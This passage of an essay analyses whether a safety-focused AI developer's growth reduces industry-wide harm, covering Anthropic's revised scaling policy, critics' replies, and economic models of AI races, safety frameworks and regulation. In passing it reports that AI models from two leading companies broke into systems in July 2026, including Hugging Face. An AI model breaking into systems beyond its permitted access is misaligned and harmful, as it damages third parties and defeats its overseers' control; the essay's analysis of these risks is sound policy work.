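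The new policy puts some conditions on arguments from marginal risk. If Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain the comparison in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report must also describe what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's executives, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must all approve. These steps make the argument more visible and somewhat harder to use, but the board and the trust can still accept it.

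### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise is that pausing until its safeguards were good enough could make the world less safe. This differs from the argument about marginal risk, which is that the company's safeguards prevent little. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

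The argument works only if the careful developer has a good influence on its rivals or on the technology. In the earlier example of five developers who each had a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, a newcomer with a 0.2% risk had to lower each rival's risk to about 0.96% to make up for its own. A pause would not reduce the total risk if the newcomer has that much influence and would lose it by stopping, but it would if the newcomer has no influence.

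Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons when it announced version 3. First, it had hoped that clear evidence of danger would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the strongest protections alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found the security needed against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

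Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, also thought the old policy created pressure to conclude that models were below the dangerous thresholds, since admitting otherwise could force a costly pause. He doubted that stopping would work as a warning. If Anthropic stopped in the political climate of early 2026, he expected people to think it alarmist and its rivals to find it easier to raise money and recruit. A company near the front of the race might be more persuasive in calling for everyone to stop. Karnofsky accepts that pausing unilaterally could be right in some future situation, but he doesn't think anyone can specify that situation well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

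### Objections and replies

Some critics object more to the broken promise than to the new policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he thinks people should still hold the company accountable, because it benefited from their trust. For reasons unrelated to the old policy, he also thinks Anthropic should stop building more capable models and campaign for a general pause.

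One of Habryka's examples is Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger replied that he had meant the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that the company would never change them. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and version 2.2 contained the footnote about competitors. But even a clearly stated condition gives outsiders little assurance if the company can remove it when it becomes inconvenient.

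Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to announce the change early than to break the promise on the day it mattered, but he worries that the company can now use its rivals' conduct to justify almost any risk. The old footnote applied when another developer reached a threshold first and Anthropic would add only a little to the danger. Now, he argues, Anthropic is willing to reach the threshold first, even if the added risk is not small. He expects this to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, had already defended the change in public. He admitted that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, but thought the new commitments still mattered somewhat, partly because they offered more transparency that outsiders could verify.

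Mowshowitz has promised that if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at significant cost, he will say publicly that he was wrong. Anthropic's pause in August 2026 does not settle the question, because it lasted only several weeks and covered only some of the company's work.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a credible warning, and they doubt a report admitting high risk would get the same reaction. They came to see the change more favourably when they considered the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept its promise, it would either have paused and fallen behind, or relied on the footnote and been tempted to claim that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. They had doubted all along that it would really pause, and they preferred that it drop the promise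 openly and publish more about its risks.

They still see serious weaknesses. Anthropic largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. The policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, though the trust can now request a review. Without waiting for its rivals, the company could have made more promises, such as minimum spending on safety or board approval before releasing very capable models. Other developers might copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness.

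Williams and Freund also argue that if, as Anthropic reasons, competition prevents any company from being careful alone, the remedy is regulation that binds them all. They think Anthropic has done less to bring about such regulation than its reasoning calls for. Anthropic has said it will publish proposals for rules that become stricter as risks increase. Such rules would address the accumulation problem better than any company's clause could, because a developer would have to keep its safeguards even if a competitor had none.

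## How a responsible developer's growth changes its rivals' conduct

In the two-firm model, the unsafe seller responded to a new competitor only by selling less at a lower price, and each use of its product still caused 1 unit of harm. A real company might also rush its next release, shrink its safety team or copy the newcomer's safeguards. Any of these would change the harm per use for all its remaining customers.

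The table shows total harm after the responsible firm enters, compared with the unsafe monopoly, when the rival's harm per use changes too:

| Rival's harm per use | Total harm, g = 0.8 | Total harm, g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% | −29% | −9% |
| Stays the same | −14% | +9% |
| Rises by 20% | 0 | +27% |

When buyers switch readily (g = 0.8), a 20% rise in the rival's harm per use cancels the benefit of displacement, and a 20% fall doubles it. When buyers don't switch readily (g = 0.2), the responsible developer's entry alone raises total harm, but a 10% fall in the rival's harm per use is enough to offset the increase.

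Nobody has measured how much a competitor's growth changes a company's harm per use. Economists have modelled the question, mostly as a race between companies to build a very powerful system. They usually study growth in a company's capability or resources, so their models apply to market share only if sales pay for faster research.

### A race in which a small lead is dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early and influential model of competition between AI companies in 2016. Bova, Müller and Harack restate it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). Each company has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The safety level is the chance that the company's system causes no disaster if it wins. Safety takes time, so a company's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every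 company with nothing. Enmity, *e*, measures how much companies mind losing to a rival. When *e* is 0, a company considers a rival's victory as good as its own, and when *e* is 1, as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the companies know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second company would have to cut its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ, which would then be its chance of enjoying the prize. If it accepts defeat, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It accepts defeat if:

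(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. With *e* at 0.5 and a rival whose capability is 0.6, the chance of disaster changes as follows when the other company grows:

| Growing company's capability | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Rival | 40% |
| 0.5 | Rival | 80% |
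| 0.7 | Growing company | 80% |
| 0.9 | Growing company | 40% |
| 1.1 | Growing company | 0% |

A responsible developer's growth makes the race more dangerous while it is catching up with its rivals and safer once it has a clear lead. A developer that starts behind might therefore do harm for years before it does any good, and it might never get far enough ahead.

However, the companies in this model all care equally about safety. The rival in the second row takes risks because the growing company could overtake it by cutting corners. If the growing company had credibly promised to keep its safety level at 0.9, its score would be 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and the rival could win with a safety level of almost 1. So a careful company need not provoke its rival into taking risks, provided the rival believes it will stay careful under pressure.

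Extra competitors raise the risk because they tend to narrow the gap between the two most capable companies. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and *e* is 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two companies, 75% with three and 80% with four.

Bova and colleagues study a way to lower *e* without any developer growing. Under a "windfall clause", companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, so losing the race is less bad for them. If they pledge half of those profits, and regard such donations as half as bad as a disaster, *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.33. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 70%. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs it.

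### Helping the more careful company

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competition between companies that differ in how careful they are. Each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of the companies' total performance, and better performance may make a system harder to keep safe. The paper then examines what happens if one company gets its computing power at half price. The model has no customers, but a developer whose sales bring in cheap capital or bulk discounts would be in much the same position.

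Whether helping a careful company improves safety depends partly on why it is careful. One company may be more careful than its competitor because it thinks safety is hard to achieve, while the competitor thinks it is easy. In that case, if only the winner can cause a disaster and the companies' beliefs differ enough, helping the careful company is safer than helping its competitor. But if the careful company is only somewhat more careful, helping it often lowers safety. If every company can cause a disaster, even a very large difference in beliefs does not guarantee that the careful company is the better one to help.

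A company may be more careful than its rival because it thinks a disaster would cost it more. In many of the cases of this kind that Jensen and colleagues solved, it was safer to help the less careful company. That company reacts more strongly to competition, so when its careful rival gets cheap computing power, it takes less care in order to keep up. For example, if the careful company has a 98% chance of avoiding disaster and its rival 90%, and their risks are independent, the chance that both avoid it is 88%. If help raises the careful company's chance to 99% but competition lowers its rival's to 85%, the chance that both avoid disaster falls to 84%. Even if the careful company were perfectly safe, that chance would be only 85%.

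A large enough subsidy to either company makes the outcome safe, because its competitors can hardly compete and the subsidized company no longer has to spend on speed. This result assumes the prize is the same size whenever the winner finishes. A company that wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake would keep hurrying. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many numerical cases rather than proving them, so there may be exceptions.

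### More competitors, and competitors with less to lose

A careful company adds a competitor when it enters the market, but its later growth may drive one out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In this model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

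Companies keep racing when there are more than a critical number of them, even though the expected value of building AGI is then negative. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk when there are fewer companies than the critical number and raises it when there are more.

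A newcomer's priorities still matter. UChicago Harris reports that a government-sponsored project designed for safety rather than speed could improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private companies to be more cautious. A commercial developer that also wants to be first is less likely to help.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule fixed the share of computing power they all spent on research at the level that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. Without the rule, the risk is 53% with two companies and 81% with four. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project,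 a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition to make three companies race at that speed, so these figures are not forecasts.

Driving one of the three companies out would therefore help a great deal in Gan's model, but taking its customers might not. Each company has some secure value, which it keeps whether or not it wins the race, and the winner also gets a prize. In the main example, the three companies are alike, and each gains about 2.75% of its expected payoff by finishing a month earlier. If one of them lost half its secure value, its gain would rise to about 3.6% by the same formula, because it would have less to lose in a catastrophe and the prize would matter more to it. So a careless rival that lost customers could have a stronger incentive to race, even though it would have less money to do so.

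### Releasing a product before testing is finished

*AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), models two identical companies competing for market share. Each can release a product now or test it first and release it later. A company that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market after the other enters.

Suppose that a safe product earns 1 in each period from the whole market, that it has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and that an unsafe product costs its maker 4.2 in liability. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 − 0.84 = −0.04 in the first period. If tests reveal every danger, the two companies would together do best to wait. But if there is a 72% chance that both products are safe, and later profits count as much as present ones, a company that gets ahead of its rival gains 0.72 × (its later share − 50%):

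| First company's later share | Gain from being first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.014 | Both wait |
| 55% | 0.036 | Both wait or both release |
| 60% | 0.072 | Both release |

In the middle row, neither company would release alone, since the gain is less than the expected loss of 0.04. But if one releases, the other bears only half that loss and risks falling behind by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

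A responsible developer's growth gives rivals a reason to rush their releases if it shows that customers stay with the company that releases first, but less reason if the developer won those customers from an earlier entrant. ChatGPT's large loss of market share is some evidence that the first-mover advantage is weak among consumers. The advantage may be stronger among businesses that have built a supplier's model into their software.

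Choi and colleagues also find the opposite problem, in which each company waits for the other to release first so it can learn from the result. This may happen when two products share dangers and tests are poor. A careful developer could then learn from its rival's mistake instead of making it, but the mistake would also harm the rival's customers and other people.

### Why the models disagree

The models differ on whether rivals slow down when one company does. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that credibly commits to going slower makes the others go slower too. Gan finds that one company's restraint can lead its rivals to either slow down or speed up. Restraint improves the rivals' odds of winning, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But with better odds they may also gain more from getting further ahead, which is a reason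 to speed up.

When one company shows a small amount of restraint, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each company's secure value, where N is the number of companies. The threshold is 3 times the secure value with three companies and 15 times with five. A company with no secure value would always slow down, which may be why the two models differ. Gan finds that even when rivals slow down, restraint by one company achieves much less than the same restraint imposed on every company.

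These companies make one lasting choice, while the two in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Disaster becomes possible when the leader's capability gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed rate. Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 5% if they kept pace with safety research. Both would prefer to keep pace if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 5% a year. That isn't quite enough to prevent a race, because each must also resist the temptation to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies always race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, and that either can happen in between.

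In the intermediate case, a responsible developer can have some influence on its rivals by example, because what each company does depends on what it expects the others to do. But its rivals have to be able to see that example. When companies can hide new capabilities for a time, each can build a larger lead before the others react, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

The models also differ on whether it is safer for one company to be far ahead. In the 2016 model, a large lead is safer because only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser can cause one too, a larger gap may lead the loser to take more risks, as Jensen and colleagues find when safety and performance do not conflict much. The break-ins of July 2026 involved models from two leading companies, which suggests that more than one developer can cause serious harm. This weakens the case for a careful developer simply getting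 as far ahead as possible.

### Safety work within a supply chain

In Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, companies that build products on a responsible developer's models spend less on safety when the developer spends more. Suppose a travel agency wants its chatbot to have 100 units of safety training. If the developer provides 40, the agency adds 60. If the developer provides 80, the agency adds only 20, and the chatbot is no safer. The developer makes the chatbot safer only by providing more than 100 units itself. It may provide too little, because the companies using its models don't pay it for the full benefit.

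In 2025, Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari modeled a supply chain with one supplier and one customer and found that weak safety rules could backfire. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to their model's simpler treatment of safety costs and its lack of competition and bargaining.

### The spread of safety frameworks

A "race to the top" happens only if rivals respond to a responsible developer by becoming safer. The best-known evidence is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and by October 2025 thirteen organisations had published similar policies.

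Anthropic's market share is unlikely to explain this, because most of the frameworks appeared while that share was small. In spring 2025, only about 9% of Ramp's business customers paid for Anthropic's products, and Claude had 1–2% of chatbot visits. If Anthropic influenced the other companies, it was probably by going first and showing that a framework was practical, which it could have done with far fewer customers.

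Government pressure explains rivals' safety frameworks at least as well as a competitor's growth does. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month and Google DeepMind revised its own. The timing suggests they were meeting a deadline more than responding to a competitor's sales. Anthropic may still deserve some credit, because it had helped invent the kind of document the governments were asking for.

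A framework also doesn't show that a company's products do less harm. Several frameworks contain clauses about competitors that can be used to excuse weaker safeguards, and the race may have spread those clauses as well as the safeguards.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that the leaders of several rival companies soon voiced support, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to match this.

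Anthropic's commercial success may have helped persuade OpenAI to accept evaluators. More of Ramp's customers were by then paying Anthropic than OpenAI, so Altman could not dismiss the proposal as a losing company's complaint. But OpenAI had other reasons to accept. Its models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and it had already paused some of its training. Its staff may also have pressed for outside scrutiny, though such pressure is hard to observe. The incidents are probably the main cause, since OpenAI began changing its conduct in August, before Amodei made his proposal.

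The pledges also do not show that evaluators have started work at either company. To fulfil them, the companies would need to give evaluators access to unreleased models and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings. Such evaluators could find dangerous behaviour and also reveal capabilities that companies would otherwise hide, which could make it easier for rivals to trust one another enough to slow down.

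On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to several layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The accord is weak evidence for a race to the top, because the government brokered it and companies with very different safety records signed it.

More safety work can also lead to faster racing. When Gan makes every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, each raises the share it spends on research from 50% to the maximum of 75%. The extra safety work still lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, but a limit on research would lower it far more.

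### Faster releases, greater investment and weaker promises

The sceptic's evidence also has more than one possible cause. The cluster of new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in September 2026 may have been rushed, but AI tools that speed up programming would shorten every company's schedule even without competition. Comparing how much testing each company did before and after a rival gained market share would provide better evidence.

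Investment was also growing long before Anthropic had many customers. Choi and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that the computing power used to train the most advanced models had grown tenfold a year for a decade. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it can't have caused most of that growth. Its success since then may have persuaded investors that AI companies can earn large revenues, which would also help careless developers raise money.

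Whether extra money for everyone is dangerous depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, suppose a company has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and its safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. If doubling performance makes the odds of avoiding disaster four times worse at the same level of safety spending, doubling all spending lowers the chance to 86%. If doubling performance makes the odds only 1.4 times worse, doubling all spending raises the chance to about 91%.

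The sceptic's best evidence is that some of the companies that weakened their pledges to pause have blamed competition. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their clauses about competitors in early 2025, when Anthropic's share was still small, so they were presumably worried about the whole field, including each other and Chinese developers.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while it was growing very fast, but the reasons it gave could have led a smaller company to the same decision. Growth may still have made the promise harder to keep, because a company with more customers and investors has more to lose by falling behind. This weakens the claim that a responsible developer's growth reduces harm, because the developer's own products may cause more harm per use as it grows.

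### Safety research that rivals can adopt

A responsible developer can reduce harm among people who never become its customers by publishing research that its rivals use. In the two-firm model with g at 0.8, a technique that cut both products' harm per use by 10% would reduce total harm after entry by 10%, even if no customers switched products. If only the responsible developer used it, total harm would fall by less than 2%.

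Anthropic's early work shows that a developer's influence on its rivals' safety practices needn't depend on sales. In 2022, before Claude was on general sale, its researchers published methods for training models with feedback from people and from other AI systems. Tsoy includes both among the standard ways for companies to make models safer. Research on the most advanced models now costs far more, and commercial success is one way to pay for it. Grants or government funding could also pay for some of it, so the contribution of the company's revenue should be measured against what safety researchers could do without it.

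Rivals are most likely to adopt safety research where the market already rewards safety, as it does with methods that make a model more reliable. Unless regulators require a filter that mainly protects people other than their customers, rivals may leave it out, even if the code is free.

Rivals may also use better safety research to go faster. In Gan's example, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept their old speed. They speed up instead, so the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan considers, speeding up cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk. Most of the benefit remains, a better result than displacement achieves in many of the earlier examples.

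Sharing capability research directly helps careless companies, but Gan finds that it could slow the race if every company published its findings immediately. No company could then get ahead by doing more research, so they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, so racing still gives them an advantage. Foreign competitors would also benefit from the findings. If a responsible developer were the only one to publish its capability research, it would not slow the race this way, because its rivals could still compete in secret.

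### Political influence

If one company's restraint achieves little, its influence over common rules could matter more than anything it does alone. In Gan's example, a common rule cuts the risk of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, so a company that raised the chance of such a rule by one percentage point would reduce the risk by about 0.7 percentage points.

Anthropic argues that commercial success gives it influence over policy. A large company can pay for more lobbying, and legislators may take its technical advice more seriously because it builds the systems they want to regulate. If it also makes a profit while keeping strict safeguards, rivals will find it harder to argue that regulation would ruin the industry.

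Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a reason for doubt, however. The company was a leading supplier to American businesses while the case was in the courts, but its market share did not protect it.

Commercial dependence can also change which rules a company supports. After Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, a rule that interrupted its sales for a month would cost it about fourteen times as much as before. Its investors, suppliers and largest customers would have reason to oppose such a rule, even if its founders still favoured it. The company might then support audits and disclosure, which it can afford, but be less keen on limits on speed.

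A company can sincerely support regulation that it profits from. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, explains that companies may want common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A purely selfish company could support a good rule for this reason.

But Fudenberg and Koh note that critics also fear government intervention would mainly protect established companies. A rule that cost every developer $10 million a year would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 rate, but 10% of the revenue of a company earning $100 million. Such a rule could help Anthropic by driving out smaller competitors, including careful ones.

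In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, driving companies away might even reduce the risk of catastrophe, since fewer would be racing. Customers would probably face higher prices and less choice. A rule that applied only to the most dangerous systems, and cost larger companies more, would restrain the leaders while giving them less protection from newcomers. A large developer's support for that kind of rule would be better evidence of its independence than its support for standards it already meets.
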